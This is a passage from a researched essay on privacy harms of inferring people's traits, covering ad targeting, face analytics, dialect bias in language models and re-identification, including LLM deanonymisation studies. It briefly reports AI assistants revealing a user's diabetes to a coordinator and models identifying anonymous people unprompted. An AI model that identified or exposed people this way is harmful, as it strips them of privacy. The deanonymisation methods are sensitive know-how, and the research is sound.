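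Facebook promised to stop such adverts, but a year later ProPublica bought more of them. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. In June 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a case that the US Department of Justice had brought under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid the largest penalty the Act allowed, $115,054, and agreed to withdraw a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to change the software that decides which users see a housing advert.

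The last change may matter most, because that software can sort people even when the advertiser has not asked it to. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts with identical targeting and checked who saw them. The audience for lumber jobs was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The study measured who saw the adverts, but nobody knows how many people missed a home or a job as a result.

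Facebook knew its users' names but did not pass them to advertisers. If it had, a hostile landlord could have harassed people as well as excluding them, but the exclusion would have been the same. Anonymity also hid the exclusion from the people it affected. A woman whom a landlord turns away at the door knows that it happened and can complain, whereas someone who never saw the advert doesn't know she was excluded.

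### Faces on the metro and in the mall

In April 2018, interactive doors that displayed adverts appeared on São Paulo's metro, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Cameras in the doors detected passengers' faces and tried to work out their age, gender and emotion as they looked at the adverts. The campaign group Access Now put the number of people affected at about 350,000. ViaQuatro, the company that runs the line, never told them.

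Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued that August, and the court soon ordered the cameras turned off. ViaQuatro argued that it recognised nobody, stored no images and produced only statistics. A trial judge under the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021) ruled against the company. She held that even detecting a face, when its owner cannot be identified, "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazilian law treats as sensitive. Her reading is much stricter than the EDPB's 2019 view that classifying people by age or gender need not involve special category data.

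The judge had no objection to security cameras, although their footage is far more useful for identifying people. She thought safety was part of a metro company's job, whereas ViaQuatro was using passengers' reactions for advertising without their knowledge. So the purpose and the secrecy mattered more to her than whether passengers could be identified.

Brazilian courts recognised a collective harm in the ViaQuatro case but compensated no individual passenger. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages, and the trial judge awarded R$100,000. Idec's *ViaQuatro is fined in R$ 500,000* (2023) reports that an appeal court raised the award to R$500,000 in May 2023. That is about R$1.40 for each person affected, and it was to go to a public fund. The trial judge had held that collective damage needs no proof that anyone suffered, but she refused damages for individual passengers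 because Idec had offered no evidence from which to calculate them. An earlier suit by three individuals had failed.

Access Now, which gave the court an expert opinion, also objected to the guesses themselves. It argued that reading emotions from faces has no scientific basis and that assigning a gender by camera violates the rights of trans and non-binary people. Assigning someone a gender this way would be no worse if the system also knew their name, because the insult comes from being put in the category.

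A Canadian case from the same summer shows more clearly what identification could add. Cadillac Fairview, a property company, had put small cameras in the touch-screen directories of twelve shopping malls. It called the system Anonymous Video Analytics and said it kept only estimates of shoppers' age and gender. The public learned of the system by chance, when someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a Calgary directory displaying code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer".

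*Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and two provincial regulators, describes software that photographed shoppers' faces, used a face recogniser called FaceNet to turn each picture into a string of numbers, and estimated the shopper's age and gender. The software overwrote each picture within milliseconds, but it sent the numbers to a supplier's server with the time and the camera's location. Investigators found 5,061,324 of these strings there. The supplier could not say why it had kept them, because the person who wrote the code had left.

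The company had hired a professor, who concluded that the stored ages and genders were anonymous. He had worked from parts of the code and had not seen the database. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020), the company said it did not know the database existed.

The regulators found no evidence that anyone had used the numbers to identify a shopper. They accepted that age and gender alone would not be personal information, but held that they became personal information when stored with a face representation, a place and a time. Cadillac Fairview disagreed. It had already switched off the cameras and it deleted the data, but it refused to promise to ask for express consent if it used such a system again.

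No shopper is known to have lost anything because a directory guessed that she was about forty. The identification view is right here that the danger lay in the stored numbers, since anyone who obtained them and had a photograph of a shopper could have looked for her visits. The system gave each face a random code that changed whenever the person left and came back, but the shape of her face would still have linked the visits.

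### An alarm for Uyghurs

In December 2020 the *Washington Post* and IPVM, a company that researches the surveillance industry, reported on a document from Huawei's website. According to the document, Huawei and Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, had tested a camera system in 2018 that estimated the age, sex and ethnicity of people in a crowd. The system could raise a "Uighur alarm" when it detected a member of that mostly Muslim minority, whom the Chinese authorities have detained in very large numbers. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups.

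Other reporting suggests that police have used such software outside of tests. In April 2019 the *New York Times* reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run software 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. No public record connects a particular arrest to such a check, so the evidence shows what the police could do but not what happened to anyone. In a city with few Uyghurs, most alarms would probably be false, but a false alarm can still lead to an interrogation.

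Identification would make this harm worse. Police who learn a Uyghur's name can find her home, relatives and travel records, and they usually check a person's identity when they detain her. But the ethnic label determines whom the police stop in the first place. An ethnic alarm can also flag a visitor the police have never heard of, whereas face recognition can only identify people whose pictures they already hold.

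### Relatives and colleagues

In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that a man had gone into a Target shop near Minneapolis to complain that the company was sending his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager later rang to apologise, the father said his daughter was pregnant. The story comes from an employee, and nobody has shown that Target's pregnancy model chose the coupons. No figures exist for how often such cases occur, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

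The daughter's father already knew who she was, so the coupons could reveal her pregnancy to him without the company identifying her. Similarly, AI assistants made hotel requests that hinted at a user's diabetes to a travel coordinator who knew whose booking it was. Hiding a name gives no protection against family or colleagues, who may also have the most power over someone who is pregnant, gay or ill. If adverts appear on a shared screen, a label on an anonymous account can expose its owner at home as easily as a label on a named one.

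### Self-censorship

The best measurements of self-censorship come from research on state surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Readers presumably feared that the government could find out who they were, so the study supports the claim that the prospect of being identified deters people. It provides little evidence about how people behave when they expect a company to guess their religion without knowing their name.

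Wang and Feamster found that nearly half of their participants were concerned once they learned which trait a model could infer from a piece of text, and the level of concern did not differ much between traits. But the eight traits did not include health or religion, and the survey did not ask whether people would write less. People censor themselves only if they know about the risk, and these participants were barely better than chance at spotting it. Inference that identifies nobody may therefore deter few people from writing now and many more after a scandal, but this is an untested guess.

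### Dialect

In all these cases, somebody built a system to sort people, but language models can treat people differently even when nobody has asked them to infer anything. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a method that sociolinguists use on human listeners, who hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker each time.

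The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They inserted each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various next words. Since the two versions meant the same, any difference in the probabilities had to come from the dialect. The results were similar overall with unmatched tweets, which are more realistic because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

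Researchers tested twelve versions of five language models, up to GPT-4. The adjectives that several of the models linked most strongly to African American English included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant", which white American students had chosen to describe African Americans in 1933. The models were less likely to match speakers of the dialect with any job, and least likely to match them with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they matched most readily.

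Hofmann and colleagues also described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said.

| Outcome | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Death, not life in prison, for first-degree murder | 22.8% | 27.7% |

The death penalty rate was about a fifth higher for defendants who had said the same thing in a different dialect, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. The researchers also tried Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not explain the results. No court would decide a case on one tweet, and other evidence might outweigh the effect of dialect.

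Training with human feedback, which companies use to make models polite, did not improve the models' associations with dialect. The favourability of their explicit statements about African Americans did rise, from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it, on a scale from −2 to 2.

The experiment does not show that a model inferred that the speaker was Black before it produced a word. It may have learned to associate the dialect directly with the insults. The speaker is harmed either way, which is a problem for the view that the harm lies in inferring the trait, because the model may not have inferred one. A rule against inferring race might not cover a system that penalises a way of speaking.

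### Names and dialect in newer models

Tests of newer models give very different results depending on whether the clue to race is a name or a dialect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of job applicants who differed only in their names, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs for race and 48,000 for gender. The table shows the gap in invitation rates for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model invited applicants with white or male names more often.

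| Model | White names minus Black names | Male names minus female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large field experiment with human employers. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names. GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap on either measure.

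*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same reversal for names. All nineteen models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated people with Black or Arab names slightly more hireable than people with white names. But when Törnberg kept the content the same and changed the dialect, all nineteen rated the writer of the African American English version less hireable. Averaged across models, the share of "yes" answers fell by 30 percentage points on hireability and by 77 points on whether the text sounded professional.

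The second figure may partly reflect judgements of style, since an informal text can sound unprofessional whoever wrote it. Törnberg also wrote the texts and added dialect features systematically, so these features may be denser than in ordinary writing. Only fifteen pairs of texts tested hireability. Still, the agreement between models from nine organisations is striking. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily check for, by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" in a text, but not the less visible one. The pattern fits that explanation, though neither study looked at how the models were trained.

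Newer models may slightly favour minority applicants based on their names but penalise them for their dialect. If so, an employer who deletes names from applications to prevent bias could harm these applicants by removing only the advantage. This matters less for CVs, which people mostly write in standard English, than for interview transcripts and social media posts.

Comparing candidates may make dialect bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to score tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in scores between dialects grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it would when ranking applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects, which contradicts the earlier finding that models behave better when race is explicit. Showing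 both together did not have a consistent effect across versions of Meta's Llama.

Housing provides a second test. Researchers have known since at least 1999 that American landlords treat callers differently according to how they sound. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked how strongly ten open models associated adjectives with a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

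q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

so a q of 0.18 means that the dialect makes the word about 20% more likely. Nigerian Pidgin raised "corrupt" most for tenants and "foreign" most for neighbours. A formal Nigerian English had the opposite effect on tenants, whom the models linked to positive words more readily than speakers of standard American English. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as origin.

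These effects are small and are weaker evidence than Törnberg's. Swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue, moved the scores nearly as much. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for roommates, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. The models were worst at predicting the least familiar dialects, and a language model had written the Nigerian sentences.

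Findings on gender are another reason not to rely on a single test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model estimated salaries between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions. Gao and colleagues had found newer models more willing to interview women, so an audit that checks only interview decisions could miss a pay gap. Part of the salary gap came from descriptions that Keita and colleagues had added to the CVs, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

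### Chatbots that adjust to the user

A chatbot can also pick up clues to its own user's background from the prompts and change its answers to suit. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this implicit personalisation. Some adjustment is helpful, but it does harm when the answers become less accurate or less complete.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares stating an identity with sounding like a member of a group. The researchers gave two small open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles about race, religion, politics and gender, and asked for a one-sentence completion of each. Some prompts included "I'm Black Male", while others made the same request in African American English or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused when the request was in dialect. Their answers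 to those requests were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text but more negative, especially about politics and religion.

The result is suggestive, but the experiment used one invented phrase for each dialect ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), which real speakers might find insulting. Results in this field also depend on how researchers signal who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements of identity changed answers more than implicit clues did. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity, and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions. These findings, together with Neplenbroek's finding that the topic of a conversation explains more than the user's traits, make it unsafe to say how much worse any group's answers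 are in ordinary use.

Knowing a user's name would add little to this kind of harm, because the chatbot guesses from what she writes. An account can make the harm last longer, since a chatbot with a memory can carry a wrong guess into every later conversation. The user would find it very hard to notice, because she can't see the answers someone else would have received.

### Guessing who is a child

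In January 2026, OpenAI began using an age prediction system in ChatGPT to protect teenagers. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, and how they use it. If it judges that the owner is a minor, or is unsure, it adds restrictions, for example on sexual role play and graphic violence.

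That policy deliberately accepts more errors about adults in order to make fewer about children. Suppose that 10% of a million users are minors and the system wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would then restrict 45,000 adults, but the burden on each would be small compared with the serious harm it might spare many children. A wrongly restricted adult can regain full access by proving her age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a selfie or in some cases an identity document.

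So correcting a wrong guess can require identification, which adds to the harm. A woman who has told ChatGPT about her depression may have chosen an account without her real name for that reason. If the system mistakes her for a child, she must either accept a child's version of the service or send a picture of her face to another company. The company may delete the picture quickly, but the request may still put her off. Adults whom the system classifies correctly never face that choice.

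### Is this only discrimination?

Most of these injuries look like discrimination, which equality law prohibited long before inferred traits became a concern. The Facebook case was resolved under the Fair Housing Act. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Neither case required a theory of privacy. On this view, calling such injuries privacy harms only adds confusion and shifts attention from how an organisation treats people to what it knows about them.

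Equality law also does not always require an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer had discriminated by saying publicly that he would not recruit immigrants, although no rejected applicant had complained. In *CHEZ* (2015), the court let a shopkeeper who was not Roma challenge an electricity company's treatment of a mostly Roma district. A victim therefore need not have the trait, which helps people a classifier has mislabelled. In the United States, testers who pose as tenants can sue landlords who lie to them.

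Cases are harder when people cannot learn that they were sorted. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, had applied for more than 100 jobs and had at least received rejections, including one in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. The woman on the cooking forum just stops seeing job adverts, and she has no reason to think that she would otherwise have seen them. *Feryn* does not help her either, because the employer in that case had announced his policy.

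Testers can fill part of this gap. ProPublica did so by buying adverts, and researchers do it by sending a chatbot the same question in two dialects. But testing only works on systems that outsiders can use, and nobody outside the forum can run its pregnancy model or see the labels.

A defender of equality law can answer that this calls for a duty to audit, not a theory of privacy. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. That is a good answer, but to compare how a system treats ethnic groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each group. After the 2022 settlement, Meta estimated users' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods to check whether housing adverts were reaching people of different races fairly. Preventing one inference therefore required making another, and who may hold the result and for how long are questions for privacy law.

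The reply also does not cover cases where everyone gets the same treatment. Cadillac Fairview's directories and the doors on São Paulo's metro analysed every face that came into view. The complaints about Target's coupons and the assistants that hinted at a user's illness were not about unequal treatment either. The Uyghur alarm is plainly discriminatory, but a better legal theory would not help, since China's constitution already prohibits discrimination against any ethnic group.

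In the Canadian case, privacy regulators could open an investigation after a news report, inspect the company's equipment and obtain the database without any shopper having to prove a loss or even know about the cameras. But they could hardly have notified the people in the database, because its five million strings of numbers came from an unknown number of shoppers, and identifying them would have required facial recognition.

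## Whether an inferred trait stays separate from an identity

Laws that regulate categorisation less strictly than identification assume that an operator can do one without the other. That assumption can fail because several inferred traits may together identify one person, and because data that no longer identify anybody may still reveal people's traits.

### How traits add up to a person

Quasi-identifiers such as age and postcode can identify a person without any sensitive trait. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, sex, date of birth and ZIP code (the American postcode). Many states were then distributing hospital records that left out names but often included those last three details, so anybody could match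 the two. Cambridge had 54,805 voters. Its five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, nearly seven for each voter, so most voters probably had a unique combination.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and date of birth uniquely identified 87% of Americans. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, could not reproduce that figure and got 61% from the 1990 census and 63% from the 2000 census. His results for less precise information are more relevant here, because a model that guesses ages does not produce a date of birth.

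| What somebody knows, besides sex | Unique within a ZIP code | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When the birth date was limited to the year, a typical American under 50 was one of about 200 people of the same sex and age in their ZIP code.

A person can also be unique without being named. To name someone, an intruder must know that a particular target has the combination or have a list that ties it to a name, as *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) points out. Sweeney later tried her method on volunteers who had shared their DNA with the Personal Genome Project. She put names to 241 of the 579 who had given all three facts, or 42%, according to Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were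 right. Many of the other volunteers were probably just as unusual but did not appear in any record she could search.

One more fact about a person can make a match much more certain. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, reexamined Sweeney's best-known match, the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. They calculated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth gave her a 77% chance of having found the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. They also showed that the chance of somebody else fitting a record equally well can be estimated accurately from a 1% sample, and that it is often small. This undercuts an argument often made by companies that release data, that a match proves little because the released sample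 leaves out most of the population.

### The narrowing arithmetic

If n is the size of a population and p is the share of it that has every trait on a list, the number of people who fit is

k = n × p

Take a city of one million and four ordinary facts about a resident, none of them sensitive.

| Trait | Share of people who have it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Five-year age band | 1 in 16 | 31,250 |
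| Occupation | 1 in 200 | 156 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 in 50 | 3 |

Multiplying the shares like this is correct only if the traits are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the others. Otherwise each share has to be the share among people who already fit:

k = n × P(sex) × P(age | sex) × P(occupation | sex, age) × P(neighbourhood | sex, age, occupation)

Suppose the occupation is midwife and nearly all of the city's 5,000 midwives are women. Knowing that a midwife is a woman then adds almost no information, so the table's three people become six. If a tenth of the midwives live in the neighbourhood beside the maternity hospital, about 31 people fit the description of a woman who lives there. But if one midwife in 100 is a man, only 50 men in the city do the job, and about three of them are in any one age band. If those three are spread evenly over the neighbourhoods,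 the expected number in each is 0.06, so a man who fits the description is almost certainly the only one. Correlation between traits therefore makes typical members of a group harder to single out, but makes atypical members easier to identify.

Language models make this mistake too. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) had models estimate k for Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. When a writer mentioned both autism and social anxiety, a model that reasoned step by step multiplied the two rates as if they were unrelated, though autistic people are much more likely to have social anxiety. A method that tracked such links came within a factor of five of careful human estimates 73% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also explain that when k = 1, somebody who already knows those facts about the writer, such as a friend, could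 recognise her, but a stranger usually could not, because no public database records most of them. The cousin who recognised the story about the onions on the cooking forum already knew such facts.

The arithmetic also assumes that the facts are right, and inferred ones often aren't. In the 2023 Reddit experiment, GPT-4's first guess matched human labels about 85% of the time. At that rate, four guesses with independent errors would all be right only about half the time. Otherwise, the final list of three would probably leave out the person it was meant to find. Even correct traits may not be enough to identify someone. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports an attempt to match photographs to genomes using traits predicted from the face. The success rate was relatively low even when the researchers used people's true traits instead.

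### Matching accounts to people

Until recently, investigators had to search for the right person themselves, and they did so only for important targets. In 2026, several teams tested whether language models could do the searching. Broadly, a model infers facts about a writer and then looks for someone who fits them, so attribute inference becomes the first step in identification.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had a model with web access look for each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of its answers were right.

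In a larger test, the model had to find the accounts of 987 people among about 89,000, using their LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision it found 45% of them, whereas a method adapted from older research found 0.1%. A third test split each of 9,781 Reddit users' activity between a general film forum and several specialist ones, and the model had to match the two parts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision it matched 3.1% of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

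These tests were easier than real cases, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity and may say more about themselves. Every target also had a match waiting in the pool. If only a share π of targets do, precision becomes

π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

where R is recall, W is the share of findable people whom the system matches to the wrong person, and F is the share of people with no match whom it matches to somebody anyway. Suppose R is 45% and both W and F are 0.25%. Precision is above 99% when everyone has a match but 64% when one target in 100 does. An attacker can recover some of the loss by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could still find 9% of the findable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match, although estimates are noisy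 when matches are so rare.

The best real-world evidence comes from 1,250 interviews about working with AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in redacted form. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33. But Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Scientists describe projects they have published under their own names, and most other people have no comparable public record. None of these matches is certain, because the interviewees' true identities are not public.

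Wen and Li therefore also invented 822 interviews, based on real people who had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models identified 15% to 28% using only what they had learned in training, without searching the web. When six of the systems reported high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could tell which answers were likely to be right. Masking names and places helped little. In a sample of interviews that at least one system had solved before masking, at least one still identified the person in 85% of cases, because a job, a project and a period of years can identify someone without a name.

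Results vary just as much for chatbot users. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports that an attacker could trace at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of coding sessions, but only about 10% in a collection of general chats. Both figures come from a loose setting that accepts 10% of false matches.

Models sometimes identify people without being told to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models an ordinary analysis task and pairs of invented datasets, with one dataset in each pair anonymous. Claude 4.5 worked out who the anonymous person was in 16 of 20 cases. An operator who asks a model only for categories could therefore also receive a name.

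Ko and colleagues also revisited the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 under code numbers. They chose 40 histories with recurring local or professional details. A model named the people behind ten of them, and the researchers confirmed each name from public sources. They point out that searches about illness, debt or family trouble then become part of a named person's biography. This supports the view that identification is the more serious act, since the searches had been readable for twenty years and the names made them dangerous to these ten people. But it also means that someone who collects enough harmless categories about a person may be close to identifying them.

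### Traits that outlast the identity

A newspaper could print a photograph of people leaving a mosque and replace each face with an invented one of the same age and sex. Readers can't identify strangers in the picture, so it passes a test of identification. It still shows that the people are probably Muslims and that one of them uses a wheelchair. A reader whose neighbour uses a wheelchair and lives on that street may learn the neighbour's religion. The hospital table similarly revealed Martin's diabetes without showing which record was his, because all ten patients who might be Martin had the disease. This kind of leak is called attribute disclosure. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* calls it arguably the most critical kind, because the confidential facts are what people want to protect.

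An anonymised image must keep much of what the original shows if it is to stay useful. Tests may also overstate how well anonymisation hides identity. Hanisch and colleagues found that researchers usually test anonymised faces and gaits with recognition software trained on ordinary data. Such software fails when every picture is scrambled in the same way, but software trained on scrambled pictures may succeed. Large test collections also make anonymisation look more effective, because a person is more likely to closely resemble someone else in a group of thousands. An attacker who knows that the person is one of twenty colleagues can identify them more easily.

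Building a system that identifies a person without revealing anything else about them is much easier than building one that keeps rich information about a person without revealing who they are. Hanisch and colleagues describe a technique for the first kind of system, called template protection, which stores a face or fingerprint in a form that lets a system confirm who somebody is but reveals none of their traits.

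Language models have the same problem in their answers. When Wen and Li instructed models to respect the interviewees' privacy, the models withheld the name in 989 answers. In 58% of those, they still described the person's job, employer, research field or other distinguishing details, which could be enough for a reader to identify the person.

European law treats identifying people and classifying them separately. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that identifies its user by a username and classifies her from her body, for example by measuring her emotional reactions to what it shows her. The GDPR's Article 9 protection for biometric data doesn't apply, because the service doesn't use her body to identify her, yet it still has a profile of her reactions attached to her account.

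### Between a category and an identity

Soft biometrics are bodily traits, such as height, build and apparent age, that describe people but are not distinctive enough to identify them. Many researchers also include clothing and accessories. *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* (2019) explains that these traits can improve a face recogniser or shorten the list of people it has to search, and describes their uniqueness and permanence as an open problem.

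Whether a soft trait only categorises a person or also singles her out depends on how many people around her fit the same description. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* gives population figures for the Pittsburgh area, which has 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. Of these, 70,000 are women aged 25 to 29, and 6,500 of those women are Black. A camera that estimated all three traits would leave 6,500 candidates across the area. But on a station platform with 300 adults from the same population, about two people would fit the description, and a detail such as a red rucksack would probably distinguish them. A guard could then follow one of them without knowing who she is, so the categories would have singled her out. *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query* (2021) reviews software that searches video for people from descriptions of this kind, such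 as a man in a green T-shirt and a black cap, though that description only works until he changes his clothes.

Whether a trait stays separate from an identity also depends on how precisely it is recorded. Many people have a limp, but a detailed recording of how somebody walks can identify them. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, software matched activity-tracker records from different days of the week to the same person. It succeeded for about 95% of the roughly 4,700 adults in an American health survey when it also had fuller demographic data, but for only 32% when it had just their age and sex.

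Software trained to recognise either traits or identities may also pick up the other. Age estimators keep some information about identity, as the face-matching tests showed, and so do emotion detectors. Kim and Riggan (2026), in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features*, trained a system on faces and voices to judge how positive and how intense people's emotions were. The system's internal numbers also helped slightly to tell people apart. Adding them to a face recogniser cut its error rate from 2.2% to 2.1% on clips of 67 actors, and from 10.6% to 10.4% on videos of 1,595 people.

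Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, found that software that helps police search video for a particular object, such as a car, could also find the same person across different recordings, even though they had trained it on data with no people in it. It scored up to 87% on a standard measure of how highly a search ranks the right matches. Some of the networks they adapted, such as CLIP, had probably been trained on data that included people, which may explain part of the result. A police force that bought such a tool to look for cars could also use it to follow people.

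### When the two stay apart

A single coarse category identifies nobody. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* estimates that 157,681 people in the United States shared the geneticist Craig Venter's sex, state and year of birth. A display that guesses a viewer's age band, changes its advert and immediately deletes the picture categorises the viewer without identifying them, even if its software could recognise a face. Many age-checking systems work this way. Somebody has to confirm the deletion, though, because Cadillac Fairview's supplier kept data about shoppers' faces after the pictures were deleted.

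The separation between inferred traits and identity weakens with each additional trait. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population, are enough to pick out one person in a million, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Inferred facts are less independent and evenly split than this, and sometimes wrong, but a company that holds months of somebody's messages can infer many more than twenty. Whether it keeps those inferences therefore matters as much as how sensitive any one of them is. A forum that stores every label under a username may eventually have a description that fits only one person, while one that discards each label learns only one thing at a time about an unknown author.

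Whether a record can be traced to a person can depend heavily on what other data is available. An interview may be traceable only because the speaker has published research, and the organisation that holds it cannot easily tell whether it is traceable. A retained dataset also becomes easier to trace as people post more and models improve.

This affects the legal test for anonymous data, which considers the cost of identifying people. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each Hacker News user they tried to identify. The analytics firm that receives the cooking forum's posts under random codes may have no access to the key, as in the SRB case, but it has the posts. If a model can identify even a few of the people who wrote them at a similar cost, the firm will find it hard to argue that it does not hold personal data about those people.

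## Which rules and defences work

If the analytics firm holds personal data, data protection law applies to it, but lawmakers must still decide what the firm should be barred from doing. A rule can restrict what data an organisation collects and keeps, whether it infers a trait, or how it uses the result. Most existing laws combine these restrictions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

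Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant on a general language model rented from another company. A customer asks for unscented washing powder, because smells have been making her feel sick lately, and for alcohol-free wine to take to a birthday party. The assistant finds both and also suggests trousers with an elastic waist. Nobody at the shop asked it to look for pregnancies, but the shop has told it to write a short summary of every chat for the customer's account, and this one includes the words "may be expecting". A month later the shop's payment software reads the summary, predicts that her income will fall, and stops offering her payment in instalments.

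### Data, inference and use

A rule about data would limit what the shop may keep and for how long. If the shop had to delete chats and summaries within a day, the payment software would have nothing to read. Deletion also protects the customer from uses that nobody has thought of yet, such as running a better model over years of old chats. But the assistant can't sell washing powder without reading her message, so the rule would not prevent the suggestion about trousers. Forbidding the shop from collecting health data wouldn't help either, because she never mentioned her health beyond feeling sick. Customers can't check whether the shop follows the rule, but regulators with the power to inspect can detect breaches fairly easily, since a record is either on the server or not. The Canadian investigators found five million strings of numbers in a database that Cadillac Fairview said it did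 not know about.

A rule about inference would forbid the assistant from concluding that she is pregnant, even if the shop deleted everything that evening. It would cover the trousers as well as the summary. A breach could be hard to prove, though. The summary is written evidence, but if the assistant had only adjusted its suggestions, the guess would have existed as numbers inside the model that nobody can reliably read. A regulator could still test the assistant from outside, much as InferPriv did, by sending it a thousand chats that mention nausea and a thousand that do not, and comparing how often it suggests maternity products. That would reveal a pattern but not what the assistant concluded about any one customer.

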